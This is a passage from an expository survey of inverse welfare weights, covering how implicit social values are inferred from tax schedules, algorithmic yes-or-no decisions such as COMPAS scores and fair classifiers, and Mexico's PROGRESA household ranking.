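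If we read the 1974 system as a statement of values, it gave a negative average weight to all single parents who earned more than, say, $3,000. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted them to be poorer, especially as it then introduced a credit to help them. Badly designed benefit rules explain the negative weights much better.

### When no weights fit at all

In these examples, some set of weights always fits the tax schedule, though some may be negative. Bergstrom and Dodds ask when such weights exist. Their main condition is that the revenue effect of two small reforms together equals the sum of their separate effects, and that small changes in tax bills don't have disproportionately large effects on revenue. The analyst can then work out the weight on the people who make each choice from the cost of lowering the tax on that choice alone.

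Each chosen income must also have someone who strictly prefers it to every other. Suppose that only one person would ever earn $40,000 or $60,000, and that she is indifferent between the two. The tax at $40,000 may imply one weight for her and the tax at $60,000 another, and she can't have both. If one other person strictly prefers $40,000 and another strictly prefers $60,000, this conflict disappears, because their weights can be set separately.

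Weights still exist at kinks in the tax schedule. Where the marginal rate jumps up, the model predicts that a group of people will earn exactly the threshold amount, and small reforms will not move them away from it. The weight there is therefore finite, although the basic formula has an infinite spike. Suppose the rate rises from 25% to 35% at $50,000, the elasticity is 0.3, and about 10,000 people earn within each 1 percent range of income on either side. The model then predicts that about 43,000 people will earn exactly $50,000. Giving each of them a dollar costs $43,000 directly. People just below the threshold earn more, which brings in $100,000, but people just above it earn less, which costs about $161,500. The total cost is about $104,500, and dividing it by the $43,000 given out yields a weight of 2.4.

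Where the marginal rate drops, some people are indifferent between an income below the threshold and one well above it. A tiny reform can make them jump from one to the other, which greatly changes the tax they pay. Bergstrom and Dodds add these jumps to the formula in the *Online Appendix for "A General Theory of Inverse Welfare Functions"*. The jumps raise the weight at the lower income, because a tax cut there attracts people who were paying more tax, and reduce the weight at the higher income.

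People may also differ in more than ability, for instance in how much they dislike work. The theory allows for this, but the tax then determines only the average weight of the people who make each choice. If the government taxes more kinds of choice than there are ways in which people differ, there may be no weights that fit all the taxes. Suppose people differ only in ability, and the government taxes both earnings and savings. Each tax implies a weight for each level of ability. If the two sets of weights differ, no weights, even negative ones, can justify both taxes.

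These complications can change the sign of the weights. Bergstrom and Dodds simulated a smoothed version of the US income tax and found it efficient, with the value of a dollar falling as income rose. When they used the actual brackets and let people bunch and jump, the tax was no longer efficient. Adding property taxes to the smoothed version also made it inefficient. The sign of the weights from a simple model is therefore weak evidence of whether a tax is efficient.

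### Small reforms and large ones

Even with the right model, the calculation shows only that small changes to the tax would not raise weighted welfare, to a first approximation. The tax could be the best possible, better only than similar taxes, or worse than similar taxes. An analyst can rule out the last case by checking how welfare changes at second order, though Bergstrom and Dodds warn that this can become quite complex. Bourguignon and Spadaro instead check that the weights fall as people get better off, which helps to guarantee a maximum in their model.

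Showing that no other schedule does better is harder, because it means comparing the tax with every other schedule the government could afford. Such proofs usually rely on averaging outcomes, which requires that if two sets of well-being levels are possible, every set in between is possible too. This can fail with taxes, since there may be no schedule under which people would choose to earn the incomes that produce the in-between levels.

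In their appendix, Bergstrom and Dodds give conditions under which a tax schedule is the best possible one for some set of weights. But one of these conditions is hard to check, and the proof does not show how to find the weights, which may differ from those an analyst has calculated from small reforms. Suppose that two people both earn $50,000 and the average weight at that income is one. Each may have a weight of one, or one may have a weight of two and the other zero. Both sets of weights imply the same judgment of every small change to the income tax, but they can imply different judgments of a large reform that leads the two people to earn different amounts.

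## Recovering weights from yes-or-no decisions

The inversions so far have relied on small changes in either direction, but many decisions are yes-or-no. Employers hire or reject applicants, universities admit or reject students, and judges release defendants or keep them in jail. An algorithm often makes or recommends the choice. Because these decisions can't be adjusted slightly, each one gives only a limit on the weight, as when a government has already raised a benefit to its legal ceiling.

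### Upper and lower limits

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, derive these limits and use the term "inverse welfare weights". In their model, a decision-maker knows certain features of each person, x, such as test scores or work history, and decides whom to treat. The "treatment" can be a job, a loan or a university place. The treatment effect b(x) is the average gain to people with features x, c is the cost of treating one person, and w(x) is the weight on each unit of gain. A decision-maker who wants the largest total of weighted gains minus costs treats people when

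w(x) · b(x) > c

An analyst who observes the decisions can divide by b(x) and draw one of three conclusions:

- Treating everyone with features x implies a weight above c/b(x).
- Refusing everyone with features x implies a weight below c/b(x).
- Treating some of them at random implies a weight of exactly c/b(x).

(A decision-maker whose weight is exactly c/b(x) is indifferent and might also treat everyone or nobody, so strictly speaking the limits include that value.)

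If gains and costs are both measured in dollars, w(x) is an ordinary welfare weight. If the gain is measured in months of schooling, w(x) is the value of a month of schooling for that person, and comparing it with weights inferred from taxes requires a dollar price for a month of schooling.

Suppose treating a person costs 1. The decision-maker treats group A, whose members gain 2 each, and refuses group B, whose members gain 0.5 each. Group A's weight is then above 0.5 and group B's is below 2. Weights of 3 for A and 0.1 for B fit these limits, but so do 0.6 for A and 1.9 for B, or 1 for both. The decision-maker may favour either group, or may be treating the people who gain most.

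The opposite decision would have been much more informative. Treating B and refusing A would imply a weight above 2 for B and below 0.5 for A, so B's weight would be more than four times A's. When costs are equal, we can tell which of two groups has the higher weight only if the treated group gains no more than the refused one.

More detailed decisions can narrow the limits. Suppose gains vary within each group, and the decision-maker treats only members of A who gain more than 1.6 and members of B who gain more than 0.8. If all members of a group have the same weight, A's weight must be 1/1.6, or 0.625, and B's must be 1/0.8, or 1.25. Without that assumption, each person's weight still has only one limit. A full ranking of candidates allows many more such comparisons, as in the study of PROGRESA.

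Sometimes treating one person means that somebody else misses out. If a university has 1,000 places, c is the weighted gain of the next applicant in line. Because the analyst doesn't know c, the decisions limit only the ratio of the weights. If the university admits A and refuses B in the example, twice A's weight must be at least half of B's, so B's weight can be at most four times A's.

If a decision-maker uses a lottery because they are indifferent between treating people and not treating them, their weight can be calculated exactly, whatever the odds. A decision-maker who treats 10 percent of the people who gain 1.25 must give them a weight of 0.8, and the same is true if they treat 90 percent. But a school may draw lots because parents think it fair, and a government may do so to find out whether a programme works, and then the calculated weight doesn't show how much they value those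 people's gains.

Randomisation also helps the analyst measure the gains, which requires comparing treated and untreated people with the same features. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, notes that this comparison is easier when an algorithm decides, because the analyst can know everything it used. He adds that if a rule always makes the same decision about people with the same features, there is no such comparison to make. When a decision sets only an upper or lower limit on the weight, the analyst therefore needs an estimate of the gain from another source, such as an earlier experiment.

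### Decisions that harm the person

These conditions assume that treatment benefits the person. Detention harms the defendant, so b(x) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The model must also include what other people gain from detention. If it included only the monetary cost and the harm to the defendant, only a decision-maker who put a negative weight on the defendant would ever choose detention.

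Suppose that detaining a defendant until trial costs a county $2,000, prevents crimes that would do $5,000 of harm, and leaves the defendant $6,000 worse off. Everyone else gains $3,000 in total. A judge who detains the defendant gives a dollar of the defendant's losses a weight below 0.5 (3,000/6,000), and one who releases the defendant gives it a weight above 0.5. The gain to others depends on how dangerous the defendant is, so the analyst can't use the same cost for everyone here, unlike in Kasy and Abebe's model.

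### Social power and equal treatment at equal merit

Kasy and Abebe suggest that the weights are one measure of people's effective social power. If a lender's rule makes sense only for someone who values gains to one group three times as highly as gains to another, the first group's interests in effect have more influence on who gets loans. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, extends this reading to a whole society's policies. The weights implied by those policies would show "whose interests are represented by the powers that be".

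Kasy and Abebe contrast this with the usual approach to fairness in computer science, which is to check whether an algorithm treats people of equal merit equally. Merit here means whatever the decision-maker is looking for, such as productivity in a worker or repayment in a borrower. An algorithm passes one common test, predictive parity, if the people it selects have the same average merit in every group. Economists have long used the same comparison to look for prejudice. If police find drugs in a larger share of the cars they search when the driver is white than when the driver is Black, they seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

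An employer who predicts productivity perfectly and hires to maximise profit always passes this test. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 80 are productive in one group and 60 in the other, and a worker's wage is half of what a productive worker brings in. At first the employer can't tell who is productive, but hiring from either group is profitable on average, so everyone gets a job. Average merit among those hired is 80 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, so the employer fails the test. Then the employer buys a perfect aptitude exam and hires only the 140 productive applicants. Average merit is now 100 percent in both groups, and the employer passes. But 60 people have lost their jobs, 40 of them from the group with fewer productive applicants.

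Kasy proves that an employer who comes close to the profit possible with perfect knowledge also comes close to satisfying predictive parity. If the aptitude test misjudges two of the 200 applicants, his formula limits the gap in average merit to about 6 percentage points. He concludes that fairness tests of this kind define bias as a deviation from profit maximisation. That conclusion is too strong when information is imperfect, because the employer in the example was already maximising profit before buying the aptitude test and still failed predictive parity. Profit maximisation depends on the least promising person hired from each group, whereas predictive parity compares the averages of those hired. The example still supports his main objection that an employer can satisfy predictive parity by predicting better while the people affected end up worse off and more unequal.

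### The COMPAS exercise

Kasy and Abebe looked for the same conflict in data on COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had used these data in 2016 to argue that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Kasy and Abebe counted a score above 4 as the treatment, reoffending within two years as "merit", and time in jail as the outcome that matters to the defendant. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In the "affirmative action" scenario, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the "perfect prediction" scenario, they gave a 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and a 1 to everyone else.

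To predict jail time in each scenario, they used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's features. The features were race, sex, age, criminal record and the severity of the charge.

| Scenario | Black defendants scoring above 4 who reoffended | White defendants scoring above 4 who reoffended | Average days in jail, Black defendants | Average days in jail, white defendants | Spread of jail time in days (middle half of all defendants) |
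|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual scores | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 59.9 |

By the standard of predictive parity, the scores become fairer with each row, as the gap in reoffending falls from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero. But the spread of jail time grows, and more than doubles with perfect prediction. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality rises at each step, both between and within racial groups. Their numbers only partly support this, because the gap in jail time between Black and white defendants almost doubles from 12.2 to 23.5 days when actual scores replace affirmative action, but then falls slightly to 23.0 days with perfect prediction. In relative terms, that last step shrinks the gap considerably, from 80 percent more jail time for Black defendants than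 for white defendants to 54 percent more.

The jail times also depend on the assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded features, a higher score is unrelated to anything else that affects time in jail. Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration" in their slides *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*.

The exercise measures how different scores would affect inequality, but it does not estimate inverse welfare weights. To estimate them, Kasy and Abebe would have needed to know how much crime each detention prevents, what that is worth to other people, and how much a day in jail harms the defendant. They would also have needed the judges' decisions, since COMPAS only supplies a score.

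### Weights that support a classifier

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, starts from a classifier, an algorithm that sorts people into those who get something, such as a loan, and those who don't. Hu and Chen look for utility weights that would lead a social planner with the same number of loans to give them to the same people. Their solution makes each person's weight inversely proportional to what that person gains:

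weight = k / gain

where k is a constant. For something that can be divided, such as money, this is the small-reform argument again. Hu and Chen use the same formula for yes-or-no decisions, where it is less informative. In the example with groups A and B, it gives weights of 0.5 and 2 when k is 1, which are exactly the two limits. At those weights, treating a member of B does as much weighted good as treating a member of A, so the planner would be equally happy with the opposite decision. The weights are compatible with what the classifier did, but they would have been the same if it had chosen different people.

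A version that Hu and Chen presented a year earlier, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), makes better use of the classifier by also taking account of the score on which it bases each decision. They multiply k/gain by a factor that rises with the score, so that the planner ranks applicants in the same order as the classifier. If two loan applicants have the same score, but the loan adds only a quarter as much to the richer one's well-being, the planner must give the richer applicant four times the poorer one's utility weight. If the richer applicant also has a higher score, the ratio must be more than four, but we can't tell how much more, because the factor may rise steeply or gently.

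The weights also depend on what the analyst counts as a gain. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that if a person's welfare is one when the prediction is correct and zero when it is wrong, training a classifier for maximum accuracy maximises a social welfare function with equal weights. An applicant whom the lender correctly turns down is then as well off as one who correctly gets a loan. Hu and Chen count the loan itself as the gain, so they would infer unequal weights from the same classifier.

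Hu and Chen then study a lender that must satisfy a fairness constraint. Their classifier draws a straight boundary between approvals and refusals. The constraint caps how strongly an applicant's distance from the boundary varies with group membership, and a lower cap counts as fairer. They measure each group's welfare by the share of its members who get approved.

Lowering the cap slightly can shift the boundary without changing any decision, which makes the classifier worse for the lender and helps no applicant. Lowering it further changes decisions, but not always in favour of the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen prove that a stricter cap can reduce both groups' approval rates and make the lender worse off. They find examples in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, where the approval rates of men and women rise and fall irregularly as the cap changes.

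Both groups can lose because such a constraint limits the gap between their approval rates, not the rates themselves. A lender who cuts approvals from 50 to 40 percent of men and from 30 to 25 percent of women narrows the gap from 20 points to 15. Some individuals may still gain, since Hu and Chen look only at each group's approval rate. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the broader criticism that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

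Hu and Chen's weights can't reveal such a loss, because the inversion holds the number of approvals fixed. If the lender has 100 applicants of each sex, the cut reduces approvals from 80 to 65. The inversion compares this outcome only with other ways of approving 65 people, and some set of weights will make it the best of these even if 80 approvals would have been better for both groups and for the lender.

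### Power or profit?

A court or a public university is supposed to consider the welfare of the people it decides about, so it makes sense to ask how much weight it gives them. But a private firm may care only about profit. Kasy describes a hypothetical company that uses an algorithm to choose whom to promote. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after and so be less available outside regular hours.

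Suppose that a promotion comes with a $20,000 raise, and that this is the employee's whole gain. The company expects a promoted employee to bring in an extra $25,000, or only $15,000 if the employee has family responsibilities. If we enter the raise as the cost, the employees who get promoted have weights above 1 and the others have weights below 1, so the company seems to value some employees' gains more than others'.

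But the company also earns something from each promotion. Subtracting these earnings gives a net cost of −$5,000 for each employee it promotes and $5,000 for each one it passes over. The weights must then be above −0.25 for the first group and below 0.25 for the second. A weight of zero for everyone satisfies both conditions, so the company might not care about any of its employees.

If an analyst leaves out the firm's earnings, a profit-maximising firm appears to give each person a weight equal to what they bring in divided by what they gain. That is 1.25 for the promoted employees and 0.75 for the others. Someone who badly needs a job gains more from it, and so gets a lower weight than an equally productive person who doesn't. These weights present the firm's profit motive as if it were a judgement about whose gains count.

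Kasy and Abebe could reply that effective power doesn't depend on motives. Employees who are valuable to a company tend to get what they want, and the weights reflect this. That is partly right, but people can also benefit from a rule they have no influence over. The promoted employees did not choose the algorithm, and they would lose their advantage if the company started selecting for something else. The owners did choose the objective, but they have no weight because the inversion covers only the people the firm makes decisions about.

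Kasy mentions a hybrid measure that would also give some weight to the decision-maker's profits. Under this measure, a pure profit-maximiser puts a weight of one on profits and zero on everybody else. Only cases where the company gives up profit for its employees' sake could be evidence that it values their welfare. For instance, if it promoted someone at a net cost of $5,000, it would be giving that person's $20,000 gain a weight of at least 0.25, unless it had another reason, such as avoiding a lawsuit.

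Kasy's later work focuses more on who controls the objective. In *The Political Economy of AI*, he argues that we can't expect profit-maximising firms to choose technologies that broadly improve welfare, however ethical their managers are. He sees more promise in strikes, boycotts, regulation and lawsuits, which can change what is profitable, than in appeals to conscience. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy decides what AI systems maximise. He wants the people affected to have a say, for example through panels of randomly selected citizens. This accounts for power more directly than the weights do, because we can often find out who set an objective without inverting any decisions.

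Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's 2025 book on the subject, asks whether these arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general, and finds that Kasy does not fully answer the question. The conditions for inverse weights, at least, are the same whether an algorithm or a manager makes the decision. They are harder to apply to a manager, who may have acted on an unrecorded impression from an interview. If that impression is also related to how much the applicant would gain, an analyst who compares applicants with the same written records will misjudge the gain and therefore the limit on the weight.

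## Recovering weights from rankings: the PROGRESA study

A yes-or-no decision gives only a limit on a weight, but a ranking compares each person with everyone else. Such rankings are common. Governments rank households for welfare programmes, and universities rank applicants. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a way to infer weights from rankings and applied it to PROGRESA, which began paying cash to poor Mexican families in 1997.

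To tell from a ranking whether a policy favours a group or the group simply benefits more, an analyst has to estimate what each household would gain. Suppose a programme ranks poor households ahead of rich ones. If everyone would gain the same amount, the programme must give the poor a higher weight. If the poor would gain twice as much, equal weights might explain the order. If the poor would gain ten times as much but rank only slightly ahead on average, the programme gives the rich a higher weight.

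### From a ranking to weights

Björkegren and colleagues first predict the programme's effect on several outcomes for each household. They compare households in villages that had joined the programme with households in villages that had not, using a regression in which the effect can vary with a household's characteristics, such as its income and the ages of its members.

The second step finds the weights that best explain the ranking, given these predicted effects. The model assumes that the value of helping household i is

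ω_i · (1 + β_c·C_i + β_s·S_i + β_m·M_i)

where C_i is the predicted change in the logarithm of consumption per person, S_i the change in sick days per young child and M_i the change in missed school days per older child. The β's are outcome weights. The "1" is the value of providing the transfer whatever its measured effects, and is the same for every household. Björkegren and colleagues call ω_i a welfare weight, but it multiplies well-being, not money, so it is closer to a utility weight. Its logarithm is a sum with one coefficient for each of five characteristics: income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household head.

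They fit the model with an exploded logit, which treats the ranking as a series of choices. The first choice is one household from the whole list, the second is one from those that remain, and so on. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(V), as in Isaak and Jessen's simulation, but here V is the value of helping the household. Suppose households A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. A then comes first with a probability of 67 percent, and B comes ahead of C with a probability of 73 percent, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49 percent. The reverse order has a probability of 2 percent. A computer searches for the weights that make the actual order as likely as possible. The model needs this element of chance because the estimates contain errors and officials may have made mistakes.

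### Telling weights and gains apart

A high weight and a large gain both move a household up the list. If the weight could depend on everything that predicts a household's gain, weights alone could account for the ranking, even with every β set to zero. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics affect a household's gain but not its weight. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

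In the Mexican data, these characteristics are the numbers of men and women in narrow age groups, such as women aged 20 to 34. Two households that match on all five characteristics that determine the weight have the same weight by assumption. If one would increase its consumption more because of its mix of men and women, and the policy tends to rank such households higher, the policy must value the extra consumption. Comparisons like this determine the β's. The model can then calculate how much of a group's position in the ranking is explained by its gains, and it attributes the rest to the group's weight.

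The assumption is open to doubt here because officials designed the ranking to predict which households were poor, and household structure was one of the predictors. A household may have ranked higher because its mix of ages and sexes was a sign of poverty, and Björkegren and colleagues warn against excluding characteristics that signal need. But they think it unlikely that the policy valued a child differently depending on how many men and women lived in the household. Almost all their conclusions stayed the same when they tried other sets of characteristics.

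An analyst who rejects the assumption can still fix some of the weights and estimate the others. Setting every ω to one shows which outcome weights would best fit a government that counts everyone's well-being equally. Setting the outcome weights in advance, for instance from medical research, shows which household weights would fit. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that only one outcome counted, with a weight of one. The household weights still favoured poorer, larger and less educated households. They also favoured indigenous households, though in most cases by less than the ranking alone would suggest.

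Omitting a characteristic that officials cared about can distort the results. If officials discriminated by race and the analyst left race out, the policy might appear to favour an income level that is common in one racial group. Or suppose a government favours needy households, but the data contain no measure of need. If needy households spend most of the transfer on food, the analyst may conclude that the government values food consumption and gives every household the same weight.

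The method also relies on the gains that researchers measured, which may differ from the gains officials expected. Officials might have expected every household to gain the same amount and ranked indigenous households higher to favour them. If indigenous households in fact gained much more, the method could still find no favouritism. Officials can't have known the measured gains when they first used the PROGRESA score, because the experiment had not yet taken place.

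### How Mexico ranked households

PROGRESA paid families an average of 197 pesos a month, or about $20 at the time. Families had to take their children to school and go to regular medical check-ups, but about 99 percent of enrolled families met these conditions, so Björkegren and colleagues treat the payment as unconditional. Officials first classified households within poor villages as poor or not poor by income per person. They then built a score that predicted this classification from characteristics such as household structure, language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the resulting lists and changed a few households' classification.

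The programme's administrators randomised when villages could join. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. A survey in November 1999 recorded the three outcomes in both groups. The main analysis covers the 7,767 households with at least one child aged 5 or under and at least one aged 6 to 16.

On average, PROGRESA raised consumption per person by about 16 percent and reduced sick days by 0.17 per young child a month. It had almost no effect on missed school days. But the effects varied a lot between households, and indigenous households increased their consumption by much more than others.

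The next table compares the ranking with the implied weights. The first column of numbers comes from the same model without the gains, so it only shows who ranked higher.

| Characteristic | Coefficient in the ranking | Implied log weight | 95% interval for the log weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.61 | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.04 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.23 to −0.14 |
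| Each household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 to −0.01 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.94 to −0.50 |

The coefficient of 0.61 means that the programme ranked indigenous households as if helping them were worth 1.83 times as much as helping otherwise similar households. Yet their implied log weight is −0.17, which puts their weight 16 percent below that of other households.

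An example with invented gains shows how this can happen. The estimated weight on log consumption is about 6. Suppose the transfer raises log consumption by 0.05 for a non-indigenous household and by 0.30 for an indigenous one. With equal weights, helping the first is worth 1 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.3 and helping the second is worth 1 + 6 × 0.30 = 2.8, which is 2.15 times as much. But the ranking implies a ratio of only 1.83, so the indigenous household's weight must be 1.83/2.15, or 0.85.

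The other weights have the same signs as in the ranking, but most are somewhat smaller. A household with twice the income gets 12 percent less weight, and each additional member adds 11 percent. If the household head finished middle school, the weight falls by about half. Björkegren and colleagues firmly reject the hypothesis that the policy gave every household the same weight.

### Does the policy defer to households?

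Households decide how much of the transfer to spend, and their decisions also affect their children's health and schooling. By the envelope theorem, a household that chooses well is indifferent between spending one more peso and saving it. A government that trusts households to choose well would therefore value the transfer itself and ignore what households did with it, and all three β's would be zero. A nonzero β measures how much more or less weight the policy gives an outcome than households do. The β's are thus estimates of paternalism, whereas Schroyen and Aasness had to assume a level of it for alcohol and tobacco.

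The estimated weight on log consumption is 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19, so consumption seems to count for more in the policy than it does for households. The weight on a missed school day is −0.48, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.03 that only just excludes zero. The weight on a sick day is close to zero and imprecisely estimated. Björkegren and colleagues strongly reject the hypothesis that all three weights are zero. By their estimates, the transfer itself accounts for 55 percent of the programme's value to the policymaker and higher consumption for about 45 percent, while health and schooling add less than 1 percent.

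VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the weight on consumption. If officials worried that parents spent too little on their children, they might have wanted the money to go to families that would spend it instead of saving it. But the officials' score predicted poverty, and nothing in its design refers to how much of the transfer a family would spend. If the exclusion restriction fails, the high weight on consumption may only show that the household types that spent more also looked poorer.

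The result for indigenous households depends on this weight. If the policy deferred to households, the β's would be zero and the predicted gains would drop out of the model. The implied weights would then equal the coefficients in the ranking, and the log weight on indigenous households would be 0.61 instead of −0.17. That weight would be a welfare weight in the ordinary sense, because Björkegren and colleagues assume that every household gets roughly the same number of pesos at the same cost. A peso for an indigenous household would count 1.83 times as much as a peso for another household.

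Here, "benefited more" mainly means that a household's consumption rose by a larger percentage. A family that saved the transfer may have valued it as much as one that spent it. The claim that the programme did not favour indigenous households holds only if the programme gave consumption priority over what families chose for themselves.

### What Mexicans said they wanted

To compare the implied weights with public opinion, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. They used price lists, which they explain in an earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022). Respondents repeatedly choose which of two households should receive money. The households differ in a single characteristic, and the amounts change from one choice to the next. Someone who is indifferent between giving 100 pesos to the first household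 and 120 pesos to the second places 1.2 times as much weight on the first.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' weights as similar to the policy's, and both sets do favor poorer, larger and less educated households. But the residents' preferences were much weaker. Residents reduced a household's weight by about 6 percent if its head had finished middle school, while the policy reduced it by about half. The residents' weights on income and household size were not clearly different from zero. They also gave indigenous households about 7 percent more weight than others, while the policy's implied weight was lower. Since a choice between sums of money reveals weights on money, the two sets of weights may not measure quite the same thing.

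Residents also placed more weight on children's schooling and health than the policy implied. Relative to consumption, their weight on avoiding a missed school day was about three times the policy's, and their weight on avoiding a sick day was substantial, while the policy's was near zero. Other survey answers suggest that they did not want the government to simply leave such matters to parents.

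When Mexico expanded the programme in 2003, it introduced a new poverty score. Applied to the same households, the new score implies a log weight of 0.06 for indigenous households and −0.07 for log income, both almost identical to the residents' figures. The change brought the score closer to residents' stated preferences on indigenous status, but also put less emphasis on helping the poorest.

### Ranking households by other values

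An analyst who has estimates of each household's gains can also start from a set of weights and work out the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues did this for several sets of weights, keeping the number of recipients fixed. The next table shows the priority each ranking gives to indigenous households and to higher incomes, and the average outcomes it would produce. The last three rankings use the policy's estimated household weights but give weight to only one outcome each.

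| Ranking | Indigenous head | Income (logarithm) | Log consumption per person | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.61 | −0.24 | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' preferences | 2.29 | −0.34 | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal household weights | 1.99 | −0.18 | 4.819 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption | 2.37 | −0.38 | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
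| Only schooling | −0.11 | 0.30 | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health | −0.02 | 0.18 | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

With equal weights, indigenous households would have ranked higher, because their consumption rose more. The preference for less educated household heads would have disappeared. A government that cared only about schooling would have ranked richer and smaller households higher, because the programme reduced their children's absences the most.

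The differences in average outcomes are mostly small. Following the residents' preferences would have raised average consumption by about 1.4 percent and cut sick days by less than 2 percent. Even these gains are probably overestimated, because the same estimates are used both to choose recipients and to predict results. A ranking will therefore tend to pick households whose gains the estimates exaggerate.

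### How much depends on the details

The sign of the weight on indigenous households depends on how consumption enters the model. Taking the logarithm of consumption makes a given sum count for more in poorer households, as did the earlier assumption that marginal utility is inversely proportional to income. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive but remained much smaller relative to the other weights than in the ranking.

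Earlier versions of the study show the same sensitivity. The first, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), measured consumption in pesos, covered 13,438 households and used a different formula for the weights. It found that indigenous households gained less than others and had a higher implied weight, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The 2022 version switched to log consumption and to households with children in both age groups, and found that indigenous households had a weight 12 percent below that of other households.

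Two further checks in the 2025 version support the same conclusion. If the analyst knows only which households were eligible, not their full ranking, the estimated weight on indigenous households is positive but again smaller than the decision rule suggests. If the analyst leaves out consumption and keeps only health and schooling, the weights hardly differ from the coefficients in the ranking. There is therefore fairly good evidence that larger consumption gains explain part of the priority for indigenous households, provided that the policy valued those gains. The evidence that the policy gave these households less weight than others is much weaker.

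The method assumes that any effects outside the three outcomes were absent or did not influence the policy. But families may have invested part of the transfer, which would raise their living standards later at the expense of consumption in 1999. If officials valued such investments, this could wrongly appear in the estimates as a preference about households or current consumption. Recipients also shared some of the money with neighbours who did not qualify. That would affect the weights if some kinds of household shared more than others, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

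The weights also apply only to families with children in both age groups in the poor villages where PROGRESA operated. They can't show how Mexico weighed these families against childless couples or the urban poor. Björkegren and colleagues estimate the effects from 6,784 potentially eligible households and extrapolate them to ineligible ones, but the results are similar without the ineligible households.

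### How many decisions are enough?

The PROGRESA study assumes that the policy maximises a weighted sum. A policymaker might instead care especially about whoever is worst off, and an observer would need to see enough decisions to notice. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, work out how many. In their model, the observer knows how much utility each of d people would get from two options and sees which option the policymaker prefers. The policymaker ranks options by a power mean:

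M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d·u_d^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is a person's utility and wᵢ their weight. If p is 1, this is a weighted sum. Lower values of p give more importance to people with low utility, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. A policymaker who adds up utilities with equal weights prefers the first, and one who looks only at the worst-off person prefers the second.

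An observer who already knows the weights and only has to learn p needs a number of comparisons proportional to log d. If the weights are also unknown, a number proportional to d·log d suffices. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 2,000.

If the policymaker gets a share ρ of the comparisons wrong at random, the observer needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons. That is four times as many when a quarter are wrong and 25 times as many when 40 percent are wrong.

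Pardeshi and colleagues tested a learning procedure on data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations valued the possible destinations for a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p and a set of weights, simulated noisy decisions from them, and tried to recover both. The estimated weights got closer to the true ones as the number of decisions grew. The estimates of p were less stable when the true value was negative, possibly because changing p then has less effect on which option ranks higher. So when a policymaker favours the badly off, it may be hard to tell how strongly.

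Björkegren and colleagues need far less data than this result might suggest, because they use five coefficients to determine the weights of all 7,767 households, with p fixed at 1, instead of estimating each weight separately. They therefore can't detect favouritism based on characteristics those coefficients don't cover. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the observer knows everyone's utilities exactly, whereas in Mexico even estimating the gains required a randomised experiment.

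## Values, political power or mistaken beliefs

No government sets its taxes by solving the optimisation problem that an inversion assumes. Legislators bargain over brackets and credits, and they inherit most of the system from earlier legislators. The recovered weights might still reflect what the public thinks is fair, but they might instead reflect the political power of some groups or mistaken beliefs about how people respond to taxes.

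Lockwood and Weinzierl think the inversion is still informative, at least for the US income tax. The top rate is often a major issue in presidential elections, so a narrow interest could not easily set it without the public noticing. If some group, such as pivotal voters or a congressional committee, does decide the policy, the weights reflect that group's values. Comparing them with the public's views would show how far the group has moved the policy.

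### US federal taxes from 1979 to 2010

Lockwood and Weinzierl inverted the federal tax schedule for each year from 1979 to 2010. They took official income figures for eight groups of households and used a National Bureau of Economic Research tax calculator to get the marginal rates for a married couple with two children. They then applied the inversion formula for people who are already working.

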